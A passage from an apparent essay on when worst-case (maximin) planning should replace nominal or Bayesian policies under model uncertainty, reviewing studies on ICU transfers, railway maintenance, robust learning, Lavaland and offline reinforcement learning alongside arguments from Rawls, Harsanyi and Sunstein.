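The worst model in a set may be very unlikely, so Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the policies on 10,000 random models near the nominal one. For the machine, with a 9-point limit and independent errors, the nominal policy averaged 97.55 and the maximin policy for separate errors averaged 95.79.

The difference was larger for the patient. At a 5-point limit, the maximin policy for linked errors has the same nominal and worst-case values as the nominal policy, so it is probably the same policy. It averaged 82.08 on the random models. The more cautious maximin policy for separate errors averaged 74.52, which is 7.56 lower, but its worst case was 6.34 higher.

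Even random errors lose the patient 18% of the nominal value. One likely reason is that a chance of death near 0 can rise but can hardly fall, so random errors worsen the patient's prospects on average.

*Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) found a much wider gap between random and adversarial errors in a model built from real hospital records. The paper studies when to move patients from an ordinary ward to intensive care before their condition collapses, using data on 174,632 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Each patient has a severity score from 1 to 10, which changes every six hours. The policy sets a threshold score, and the hospital transfers every patient at or above it if a bed is free.

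With so much data, the margins of error on the transition probabilities are only on the order of 0.0001 to 0.001. Grand-Clément and colleagues first simulated the hospital with 20 random models from within the 95% confidence intervals. Mortality differed from the nominal figure by 3.84% on average and by 8.82% at most. They then used the worst-case models for each policy. Mortality rose by 18% to 23% in their mildest uncertainty set, and by 40% to 50% in two wider sets, whatever the threshold.

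Random errors in 130 probabilities partly cancel, but the worst case in the set with separate errors puts every patient's chance of death at the top of its interval and the chance of recovery at the bottom. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider such coordination unlikely and trust their two sets with linked errors more. But the worst models in those sets can include probabilities outside the confidence intervals. In one example from the wider set, 20 of the 130 probabilities were outside, one by a large margin. The 40–50% increase is therefore partly a result of models that the data count against.

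In a simplified model of a single patient, the best threshold was a score of 6 under the nominal model and 5 under the worst case. With a threshold of 5 instead of 6, the hospital transfers 27.1% of patients early, up from 10.2%. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the maximin policy never has a higher threshold than the nominal one. However, the exact thresholds depend on rewards that the researchers set by hand, and the maximin threshold does not prevent the large rise in mortality.

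Planning for the worst case leads to earlier transfers when the hospital is protecting patients on the ward, but it can lead to later ones when the aim is to protect the supply of beds. Suppose the hospital wants the lowest mortality possible while keeping average intensive care occupancy below 72%. Under the nominal model it would pick a threshold of 5, but occupancy would reach 74.0% under an unfavorable model. A hospital that plans for the worst case picks 6 instead, which keeps occupancy at 71.9% and transfers far fewer patients.

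### A railway whose condition soon becomes clear

In these tests the agent receives no evidence that could correct its policy. *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning* (Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that does receive such evidence while maintaining Swiss railway track. The track's condition has four grades, from very good to very bad, which the agent can judge only from noisy measurements of the track's shape. Every six months it can do nothing, pack down the stones under the track (tamping) for 50, or renew the foundations for 2,050 to 4,050. The track's condition adds a cost of 100 per half-year if it is very good and 8,000 if it is very bad.

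The model error comes from limited data. Arcieri and colleagues had 62 series of 20 measurements each, from which they drew 12,000 plausible models. Their main policy is a Bayesian policy over these models rather than a maximin one, though they call it robust. They compared it with a nominal policy based on the average value of each parameter. In each simulation they drew the true model at random from the same distribution and ran it for 50 steps, or 25 years.

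| Policy | Average cost, visible condition | Average cost, hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 13,377 | 14,526 |
| Nominal, with average parameters | 13,493 | 14,478 |
| Tamping every time | 16,072 | 16,072 |

When the agent can see the track's condition, the two planned policies differ only if the track is bad but not very bad. In that case the Bayesian agent tamps the track and the nominal agent renews it, which saves the Bayesian agent less than 1% overall. When the condition is hidden, the nominal policy does better by 48, which is within the sampling error. The Bayesian agent should have had the advantage, because the test models came from the distribution it planned with. The fact that it didn't do better suggests that uncertainty about the parameters mattered little here, although both policies used an approximate planning method that may have hidden a small difference.

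The track changes slowly, and the agent's belief about its condition usually became accurate within a few measurements. After that, the agent nearly always chose the best action. The measurements corrected the agent's belief about the track but not its model, because the weights on the 12,000 models stayed fixed throughout.

Relying on a single plausible model was riskier. Arcieri and colleagues tested five policies, each based on one sampled model. The policies' average costs ranged from 14,590 to 16,497, so the worst was more expensive than a policy of always tamping.

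In a separate test, the most expensive run cost 123,800, more than eight times the average. The agent's model was exactly right in that test, so the loss came from bad luck, which maximin over models does not guard against.

### Replanning while the model improves

An agent can also correct the model and compute a new policy as the data come in. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) start with almost no knowledge of the transition probabilities. They collect some runs, narrow the intervals for the probabilities and compute a maximin policy for those intervals. They repeat these steps for as long as they like.

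Suilen and colleagues' main method treats each interval as if it rested on earlier observations. It counts these as 10 observations when new data fall inside the interval but only 5 when the data fall outside, so a wrong interval moves faster. They compared this method with standard statistical intervals, with intervals from an older learning algorithm called UCRL2, and with a nominal policy based on point estimates. They measured how well each policy did in the true model, which they had fixed in advance.

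In one test, a betting game, the agent starts with 10 coins and can bet in six rounds. In the unfavourable version it wins only 20% of the time, losing an average of 0.6 coins for each coin it bets, so the best policy is never to bet. The maximin agents followed that policy from the start, while the nominal agent needed almost 10,000 runs to find it. The nominal agent's estimates begin at even odds, so one or two lucky results can make a bet look profitable, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

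In a favourable version with an 80% chance of winning, the maximin agents were cautious only briefly and learned to bet as their intervals narrowed. The new method was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, although standard intervals did about equally well in some of them.

Maximin policies can also choose bad actions when their intervals are wrong. In another test, the agent has to pass through a chain of 30 states, and any failure sends it back to the start. The best action succeeds 95% of the time and the worst only 5%. An agent that always takes the best action needs about 69 steps on average, but one that takes the worst action in the last state before the goal needs about 1,300. After about five runs, the agents using the new method and the standard intervals both chose wrong actions because of bad estimates. They recovered within about 100 runs. UCRL2 made a similar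 mistake after about 1,000 runs and took more than 100,000 to recover. The nominal agent was less sensitive to this problem, but it often predicted more reward than it received, while the maximin agents usually received at least as much as they predicted.

Suilen and colleagues obtained these results by collecting data with an optimistic policy, which assumes the best model in the intervals, and using the maximin policy only for the result. This is harmless in a simulator, but it matters when real actions can be catastrophic. For example, one of their environments is about avoiding aircraft collisions, and using an optimistic policy to collect that data with real aircraft could cause collisions.

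### Dangers that the designer forgot

An agent can be unsure how good or bad the results of its actions are, as well as what those results will be. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested this in Lavaland, a small grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer writes a reward function for a training map with 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also has 5% lava, which destroys the robot, but the designer never thought of lava and gave it no penalty. A robot that takes the reward function literally may walk through the lava.

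Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. Any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the true reward for lava remains uncertain. The robot samples several possible reward functions and plans for the worst of them.

Averaging over the possible rewards would not have helped, because the expected total reward depends only on the average reward for each type of terrain. A Bayesian agent therefore behaves exactly like a nominal agent that uses those averages. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average reward is about 0 and the agent treats it as harmless. When the uncertainty is about transitions instead, averaging over models can change what the agent does.

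Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs that touched lava. The cautious robot touched it less often than the literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both did worse when they first sorted the terrain with a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, and caution about unfamiliar terrain can't help much when lava looks familiar.

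The planner worked better when it took the worst case for each step separately than when it took one worst case for the whole route, probably because a small sample of reward functions may not include one that penalises every dangerous terrain at once. The choice of zero point also mattered. If the designer gives one option a value of 0 under every possible reward function, the robot takes it unless another option is better under all of them. The option valued at 0 becomes the safe fallback, even if the designer chose the zero point for convenience.

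Lavaland is an old and very simple example, with a linear reward function and a map small enough for exact planning. The measure also doesn't penalize detours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

Researchers have since applied worst-case planning to real robots that learn their models from camera images. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, October 2026) describes a robot arm with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. One of the robot's tasks is to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Whether the egg flips over depends on its weight and on how much oil is on the spatula, neither of which the robot can observe directly.

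At each step, an adversary changes the world model's prediction to the worst one that is still plausible. Seo and Bajcsy limit it to predictions close to the original and exclude states unlike those in the training data. They illustrate the need for such limits with a toy car whose steering sometimes reverses. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because there is no turn to reverse. An adversary with too much freedom can still change the prediction so that the car turns into the obstacle, which makes the safe action look dangerous.

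On the real arm, a robust safety filter, which steps in when it foresees a failure, reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In another test, the arm's success rate rose from 35% to 70% when it used worst-case predictions to choose among proposed actions. These results are more convincing than those from a simulation in which the researchers choose the model errors, because the errors came from real objects. But the failures were frequent, and a ruined egg is a moderate loss, so the experiments are weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

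### How the losses and tests differ

The table compares the problems on the size of the worst loss, the speed of correction and the choice of test models.

| Problem | Worst loss reported | Does evidence correct the agent in time? | Test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 15% of nominal value | No new evidence | Adversarial and random |
| Patient | 68% of nominal value | No new evidence | Adversarial and random |
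| Intensive care | 40–50% higher mortality | No new evidence | Adversarial and random |
| Railway | Over eight times the average cost, from bad luck | Yes, within a handful of measurements | Random |
| Betting and chain | Lost coins or long delays | Yes, but it can take thousands of runs | One fixed model each |
| Lavaland | Loss of the robot | No, the first contact is the last | Random maps with lava |
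| Robot arm | A failed task | A single mistake can ruin the attempt | Real objects |

Death and lava are the only catastrophic outcomes in these experiments. Very bad railway track is expensive, but a renewal usually restores it, and the losses in the machine, betting, chain and robot problems are moderate. In the two medical problems, every policy carries a risk of death, so the agent cannot remove the risk by refusing one action. Lavaland is the closest to the two-door problem because it is the only experiment with a ruinous action that the agent can avoid, but it is also among the simplest.

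The benefit of maximin depended less on the size of the worst loss than on whether the agent could avoid it. With separate errors, the maximin policy for the patient avoided about 7 of the 68 points that the nominal policy could lose, because every dose left the patient at risk. The possible loss was much smaller in the unfavourable betting game, but the maximin agent avoided all of it by keeping its coins.

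## Under what conditions should maximin replace the nominal policy?

In the two-door problem, a maximin agent walks away whenever it considers a 70% accurate sensor possible. How sensible that is depends on how likely the weaker sensor is and how much the agent loses if it meets the tiger. The table varies that loss while keeping the gain at 10 and the penalty for listening at 1. The nominal agent assumes that the sensor is 85% accurate and opens a door at the lead that is best for that accuracy. Walking away beats the nominal rule on average when the chance of the 70% sensor is above the value in the last column.

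| Loss | Nominal rule | Value at 85% | Value at 70% | Walk away if the chance of the 70% sensor exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | lead of three | +5.16 | −4.43 | 54% |
| 1,000 | lead of four | +3.32 | −32.3 | 9% |
| 10,000 | lead of five | +1.15 | −144.8 | 0.8% |

Each limit is the break-even probability v/(v + u), where v is what the rule earns with the better sensor and u is what it loses with the weaker one.

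A larger loss makes the nominal agent more careful, but the extra care reduces the risk less than the agent calculates if the sensor is less accurate than it assumes. Each additional step in the lead divides the odds of opening the wrong door by 5.7 if the sensor is 85% accurate, but by only 2.3 if it is 70% accurate. At a lead of five, an agent that assumes 85% accuracy calculates that its chance of meeting the tiger is about 1 in 5,800. If the accuracy is actually 70%, the chance is about 1 in 70.

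The table overstates the case for walking away because it compares fixed rules. An agent in doubt can wait for a larger lead before opening a door. With a loss of 10,000, opening at a lead of six instead of five lowers the value at 85% by 0.02 and improves the value at 70% from −144.8 to −66.5. If the agent picks the best lead for each level of doubt, the three limits rise to about 59%, 14% and 1.7%. The agent can also learn about the sensor as it listens. Suppose the loss is 100 and the agent opens a door after three identical reports but walks away at the first contradiction. This rule beats walking away immediately as long as the chance of the weaker sensor is below 62%.

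### What maximin adds to ordinary caution

None of this requires maximin. A Bayesian agent with a trustworthy weight for the weaker sensor also walks away once that weight is high enough, and 2% may be enough when the loss is 10,000. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) makes a similar point about regulation in *Maximin*. He calls the rule a terrible idea for regulators in general but lists four situations in which it is attractive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer as maximin in two of them, when the worst case is very bad and fairly likely, and when it is unlikely but so bad that it still dominates the expected value. The other two are "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

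Maximin makes a difference when the agent can't tell whether the chance of the 70% sensor is above or below the limit. Suppose it knows only that this chance is between 0 and 5%. With a loss of 1,000, the nominal rule is worth 1.54 even at 5%, so the agent can open a door without knowing the exact figure. With a loss of 10,000, the rule is worth +1.15 at 0 and −6.15 at 5%. A maximin agent then walks away, while a Bayesian agent has to pick a number from the range, and its decision depends on which one it picks.

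Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends first checking whether a regulation's benefits exceed its costs across the whole range of possible outcomes. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials don't need probabilities to know they should adopt it. He calls this kind of uncertainty bounded. The choice of decision rule matters only when the bounds include both good and bad results.

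### Why an agent might plan with a range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, show that acting on a range of probabilities instead of a single one can follow from a consistent set of principles, though many decision theorists consider it irrational. They start from an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer betting on urn A. No single probability fits this pattern, because red and black in urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two must add up to 1.

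Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the pattern with an agent that considers several probabilities possible and values each bet by the lowest expected utility among them. They prove that an agent behaves this way exactly when its preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are standard:

- The agent can rank all its options consistently.
- If one option is at least as good as another in every state of the world, the agent ranks it at least as high.
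- Preferences are continuous, so mixing a small enough chance of something else into an option does not reverse a strict preference.

The other two concern mixtures. *Uncertainty aversion* means that an agent indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose the colour for a bet on urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. *Certainty-independence* means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third option. An uncertainty-averse agent might reject that stronger requirement. It finds bets on black and red in urn B equally attractive, but mixing each equally with a bet on black leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the same even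 chance as the coin toss, which the agent may prefer.

An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks each option f by

the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over the probability distributions P in a set C

where u is its utility function. A sixth axiom, that the agent is not indifferent between everything, makes C unique. In the two-door problem, C could contain every weight for the weaker sensor from 0 to 5%.

The theorem doesn't specify how wide C should be. If C contains a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and if it contains every distribution, the agent follows the textbook maximin rule. Both agents satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore rebut the objection that maximin is incoherent, but an agent still needs another reason to plan with a wide C.

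### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known attempt to say when maximin is reasonable comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives his three conditions for playing safe:

- There is no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
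- The maximin choice guarantees an acceptable result, so the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
- The alternatives have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls didn't consider maximin a general rule for choices under uncertainty. As *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* defines it, his version is the strict textbook rule, so an agent following it would never open a door in the two-door problem, however accurate its sensor.

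In later work Rawls said that the lack of probabilities played only a minor role in his argument and that the other two conditions were crucial. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. An agent may lack sharp probabilities and decide as if they were unfavourable, or it may guard against bad luck by giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when it knows how likely they are. Rawls's later position fits the second reason. An agent that doubts its model has the first reason, so it cannot treat the lack of reliable probabilities as minor.

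The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) turned the three conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy, which Sunstein discusses in detail. Gardiner's example is a choice between two options with unknown probabilities. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The second option seems right because an extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, and he argues that climate change and genetically modified crops both meet the conditions.

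Sunstein finds this too hasty. Stabilising the climate is very expensive, so it is implausible that regulators should care little about what they give up, and he thinks the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date. He would keep the spirit of the conditions but ask instead how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one loses by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without probabilities, provided they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

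An agent with an uncertain model needs a slightly longer list of conditions than Rawls's, because it may be able to collect data, choose its own uncertainty set and try again.

| Condition for using maximin | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| The loss dwarfs the gains and is final | Rawls: the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes |
| A safe fallback exists | Rawls: the guaranteed result is acceptable |
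| Data cannot push the danger below break-even | Rawls: no secure basis for probabilities |
| The uncertainty set is defensible | Gardiner: the threat is realistic |
| There are few chances to learn | Rawls: the choice is unique and irrevocable |

### The loss dwarfs the gains and is final

Suppose officials must decide whether to ban a new technology. If they allow it, the result could range from a net gain of $2 billion a year to a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin they would ban it, because losing $10 million is worse than losing nothing. Sunstein suggests that a society that can easily bear a loss of that size might reject the rule, and perhaps even choose the option with the best possible outcome.

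The numbers alone don't determine whether a loss is large in the relevant sense. Rawls himself gave an example of maximin going wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. One lottery pays 0 or n, and the other pays 1/n or 1. With n = 100, maximin selects the second lottery, which guarantees at least 0.01 but rules out winning 100. That choice is absurd if the prizes are pocket money, but reasonable if the chooser will die without the 0.01. An agent's rewards therefore have to reflect what each outcome is worth before anyone compares the loss with the gains.

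In the two-door problem, a loss ten times the gain is a weak reason to use maximin, because walking away beats the nominal rule only if the agent thinks the weaker sensor is more likely than not. At a hundred times the gain, a 9% chance of the weaker sensor is enough, and people often misjudge chances of that size. At a thousand times, the threshold falls to 0.8%, and few agents could show that the weaker sensor is less likely than that.

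Finality matters because it determines the true size of the loss. If the agent could escape the tiger at a loss of 10, then meeting it would be a loss of 10, whatever penalty the problem assigns to opening that door. The best rule would then be the same for both sensors, so maximin would choose the nominal policy.

### A safe fallback exists

Maximin can protect an agent only when a better action is available, and the doctor in Goyal and Grand-Clement's medical problem had none. Regulators can face the same difficulty when a precaution also has a terrible worst case. Sunstein notes that strict regulation of genetically modified crops could deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition.

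The fallback doesn't have to be perfectly safe, however. Suppose that the agent in the two-door problem can't walk away and has to open a door eventually. With a loss of 10,000, the nominal rule of opening at a lead of five is worth −144.8 if the sensor is 70% accurate. Waiting for a lead of ten raises that to −17.1, but it lowers the value from +1.15 to −4.29 if the sensor is 85% accurate. An agent with serious doubts about the sensor should probably wait for a lead of ten, even though no available policy guarantees a good result.

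With a loss of 100, a lead of four gives the best guarantee without walking away. It is worth −2.94 with the weaker sensor, compared with −4.43 for the nominal rule. Switching to it therefore gains only 1.49 with the weaker sensor and lowers the value at 85% by 0.97. This suggests that maximin should replace the nominal policy only when some available policy has a much better worst case and gives up little if the nominal model is right.

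### Data cannot push the danger below break-even

An agent that can easily test its model should usually do so before it resorts to maximin. For each loss in the two-door problem, no rule for opening a door is worth more than walking away if accuracy is below a certain threshold. The table shows this threshold and roughly how many test readings would put the whole 95% confidence interval above it if 85% of the readings were correct.

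| Loss | Lowest accuracy at which playing is worthwhile | Test readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.6% | about 40 |
| 1,000 | 78.9% | about 130 |
| 10,000 | 82.7% | about 940 |

Even 940 readings may be easy to collect, because a technician who knows where the tiger is can test the sensor all day without opening a door. In that case the condition for maximin fails even though the possible loss is enormous, and an agent that walked away without testing the sensor would needlessly give up a gain.

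The condition holds when the agent can discover the danger only by taking the dangerous action, as with the action that needed about 30,000 clean trials. It also holds when the tests would miss the error, as with the sensor that repeats its first mistake for the rest of an episode.

Sometimes the agent can wait for better information. Sunstein quotes guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget that suggested deferring a decision when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, but warned that delay also does harm. During a pandemic that harm can include many deaths, and the missing data that make delay attractive also make the harm hard to calculate. In the two-door problem, the only harm from delay is the penalty for listening, because the tiger never moves.

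### The uncertainty set is defensible

The maximin choice is also sensitive to the lowest accuracy in the uncertainty set. With a loss of 10,000, an agent that considers accuracies down to 84% opens a door at a lead of six and guarantees itself 0.70, while one that considers accuracies down to 82% walks away. Whoever sets the lower limit therefore has to be able to defend a difference of two percentage points.

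A confidence interval from 940 readings is a reasonable defence of an uncertainty set, but the claim that nobody can rule out a useless sensor is not. If the set includes a sensor that is right half the time, the agent walks away whatever the loss and however much it tests, so the data no longer affect the decision. A subtler failure occurred in the hospital study by Grand-Clément and colleagues, where some worst-case models used transition probabilities outside the confidence intervals. A set can also be too narrow. For example, a set that allows only fixed multiples of the estimated probabilities excludes any catastrophe missing from the data.

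Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is meant to exclude far-fetched models, but Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. So an agent using maximin cannot avoid probabilities entirely, though it needs only a much rougher judgement of whether a model is plausible enough to include. When the loss is very large, even that judgement becomes difficult, because models with a probability well below 1% can matter.

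### There are few chances to learn

An agent that faces the same problem many times can benefit from first finding out which model is true. Suppose nobody can test the sensor in advance, so the agent has to estimate its accuracy by listening many times at one pair of doors and measuring how one-sided the reports are. With a loss of 100, it needs about 40 reports, for a total penalty of 40. That penalty is too large for a single pair of doors, where the nominal rule is worth at most 5.16. If the agent will use the same sensor at 1,000 pairs of doors, it recovers the 40 after about eight pairs.

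With a loss of 10,000, the same approach takes about 940 listens, and opening doors afterwards is worth only 1.15 each time. The agent therefore needs more than 800 further episodes to make up for the listening penalty. It should walk away from every episode if it expects 50 of them, but accept the penalty and learn if it expects 5,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction when it defends Rawls. It accepts that maximin is irrational in most uncertain choices, especially where people can recoup their losses and choose again. The people in Rawls's thought experiment cannot do this, because their choice of principles is permanent. For an agent with an uncertain model, the case for maximin depends on whether the agent can learn before a catastrophic loss, which repetition alone does not ensure. In the unfavourable betting game that Suilen and colleagues tested,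 the nominal agent could afford to lose coins while it corrected its estimates. If the first serious mistake ends the run, planned repetitions help only if some harmless action also provides evidence.

### When the agent has only old data

In some problems, the agent must choose a policy using only a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's treatment history. Researchers disagree about how much pessimism helps in these problems.

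The case for pessimism rests on a difference between two kinds of error. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider any agent that picks the option with the highest estimate. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimate, x* the best option and x̂ the chosen one. They prove that

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of {[f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]} + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

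The minimum is small if there is at least one good option that the agent doesn't underestimate much, but the maximum is small only if the agent doesn't overestimate any option much. One large overestimate can therefore ruin the guarantee, while many large underestimates may not weaken it.

A naive agent, which takes the data at face value, may therefore need data about every policy to get a good guarantee. Even unlimited records of a nearly optimal policy may not be enough, because the agent can choose another policy that the records barely cover. Buckman and colleagues expect this to be common in practice. Most problems have many more bad policies than good ones and too little data to cover them all, so a policy that looks good by mistake will probably be bad.

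A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimated value. Let μ(π) be the margin of error for the value of policy π, and let α run from 0 for a naive agent to 1 for a fully pessimistic one. The bound on the agent's shortfall becomes

min over π of {shortfall of π + (1 + α)μ(π)} + (1 − α) × max over π of μ(π)

Suppose the best policy has a margin of 0.1 and some other policy has a margin of 5. The naive agent's bound is 5.1, and the fully pessimistic agent's is 0.2. Buckman and colleagues say the best α generally lies between the extremes, but their formula alone does not show this, since raising α can never increase the bound. The argument for an intermediate α has to come from performance in ordinary cases, which a worst-case guarantee does not measure.

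A result from the following year seems to contradict this. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study the simplest version of the problem, where the agent chooses one of k actions after seeing nᵢ past results for each action i. It picks the action with the highest value of

average past result + α/√nᵢ

Here a negative α makes the agent pessimistic about actions with few records, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 makes it greedy, so it picks the action with the highest average. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of agent are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. Their worst expected shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the least-tried action.

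The two results are compatible. In Xiao and colleagues' worst case, the data may contain little information about the best action, and a pessimistic agent then tends to miss it. Buckman and colleagues' bound also becomes large in that case, because every good policy has a wide margin. Pessimism helps when at least one good action is well documented, while optimism helps when all the bad actions are, because an unfamiliar action is then probably good.

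The situation that favours pessimism is more common in one simple model. Xiao and colleagues compare upper bounds on the shortfall when a fixed number of actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one record each. With two actions, pessimism has the better bound at least half the time. With ten actions, five of them with unlimited data, it does so at least 99.6% of the time. Pessimism also does better in most of their simulations with many actions. But they prove that no rule comes close to the best possible performance in every problem, so which rule is "optimal" depends on how one weights the problems.

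Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that does single out pessimism. For each problem, they divide the agent's shortfall by the error that would remain in estimating the best action's value even if the agent were told which action was best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records, whereas for the greedy and optimistic rules it can exceed any such limit. Agents are thus held to a higher standard when the records contain good information about the best action. That is reasonable, though the paper presents the criterion as a characterisation of pessimism, not a proof that everyone should be pessimistic.

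Problems with many steps are harder because the agent may need records of a whole sequence of actions. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) assume that the data-collection policy is fixed in advance, as is common where experiments are dangerous. With A actions, S states and episodes of H steps, getting within ε of the best policy can take on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes. For two actions, 20 steps and more than 20 states, the numerator is already about a million. They prove similar upper bounds for pessimistic and naive methods and do not expect pessimism to have a major advantage in the worst case. They also warn that most successful tests of such methods use data from a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, which is unrealistic and favours pessimism.

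A catastrophic action changes the comparison, because in these minimax results the agent has no prior reason to think one action is safer than another. In the simple problem with k actions, every average reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent could lose as much by missing a good action as by taking a bad one. If the agent instead has a safe fallback worth 0, and wrongly refusing the risky action gives up at most 10 while wrongly taking it can lose 10,000, pessimism has a much better worst case. This is true even if the records contain almost no information about the risky action.

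## When does maximin give bad advice?

### A plane crash that almost never happens

Critics often complain that maximin ignores probabilities. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it requires a flight, and the plane might crash.

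In Harsanyi's example, someone can take a poor job in New York or fly to a good one in Chicago. The textbook maximin rule compares only the worst outcomes, which are the poor job and death in a plane crash, so it selects New York no matter how unlikely a crash is or how good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi thinks this is plainly irrational, and adds that anyone who followed the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He blames the rule's lack of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks, a sensible traveller will at some point decide to fly, but under the rule the choice changes only when the chance is exactly zero.

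The argument assumes that maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes alone, and that a rational choice depends on how likely those outcomes are. The second premise is hard to deny when the traveller roughly knows that probability. The first is true of the textbook rule but not of maximin over models. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 1 more than the New York job, death is a loss of 100,000, and, based on airline records, at most 1 flight in a million crashes. Under the worst model, the expected value of flying to Chicago is still about 0.9 higher than that of taking the New York job, so a maximin agent flies.

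The same objection applies to maximin over models, however. Suppose an engineer claims that this type of plane has a fault that makes it crash once in 10,000 flights. In the engineer's model, the flight is worth −9. A maximin agent that includes this model in its uncertainty set stays in New York, whether it thinks the engineer has a 50% or a 0.1% chance of being right. A Bayesian agent would stay only if that chance were above about 9%.

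The best reply to Harsanyi's example is that it doesn't cover agents who have no trustworthy estimate of the chance of disaster. His traveller can estimate roughly how likely a crash is. Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but he says this happens only when its choice has nearly the highest expected utility. He thinks expected utility is right whenever the two rules differ substantially. His examples support this well when people can roughly estimate the probabilities, but much less well in the situations that Rawls's conditions describe.

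### A catastrophe on every side

Harsanyi keeps the New York job safe by assuming that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Without that assumption, a car might hit the New Yorker on the way to work. Death would then be the worst outcome of both jobs, and the textbook rule would not favor either one.

When the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, and so on, a tie-break Harsanyi mentions in a footnote. If there is even a tiny chance of a fatal car accident in New York, the worst outcome is death in both cities, and the same tie-break selects Chicago because an excellent job is better than a poor one. It does so even if the plane is almost certain to crash. Without the risk of a car accident, maximin would reject the flight however small the chance of a crash.

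Maximin over models seldom produces exact ties, but an almost irrelevant difference may decide its choice. Suppose an engineer can repair a dam or leave it alone, and the dam could collapse either way, for a loss of 10,000. Nobody has seen a collapse in 480 similar repairs or at 500 similar dams left unrepaired. If the dam holds, repairing it gains 3 and leaving it alone gains 1.

| Option | Upper limit on the chance of collapse (3/n) | Worst-case value |
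|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.625% | −59.5 |
| Leave alone | 0.6% | −59.0 |

The maximin agent leaves the dam alone. Twenty extra cases in the records are hardly any evidence that inaction is safer, yet the agent gives them more weight than a gain three times as large. A Bayesian agent that starts by treating every probability of collapse as equally likely values repair at −17.8 and inaction at −18.9, so it repairs the dam.

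A defender of maximin could answer that a difference in evidence should count, and would be right with 5,000 records on one side and 50 on the other. The defender could also blame the uncertainty set. If only an earthquake could destroy the dam, and would do so with or without a repair, then the unknown chance of destruction is the same for both options. When the set links the two chances, the repair is better in every model, and the maximin agent chooses it. A set that leaves them unlinked leads to bad advice because it treats one danger as two. If the dangers really are separate and equally poorly understood, there is no safe fallback, and maximin offers little guidance.

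### Where the set stops

The rule also doesn't specify which models belong in the set. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem tested its sensor 100 times and got 85 correct readings. If it uses a confidence interval for the sensor's accuracy as its uncertainty set and keeps the original loss of 100, it still has to decide how wide the interval should be.

| Confidence level | Lowest accuracy in the set | Maximin policy | Guaranteed value | Value if the accuracy is 85% |
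|---|---|---|---|---|
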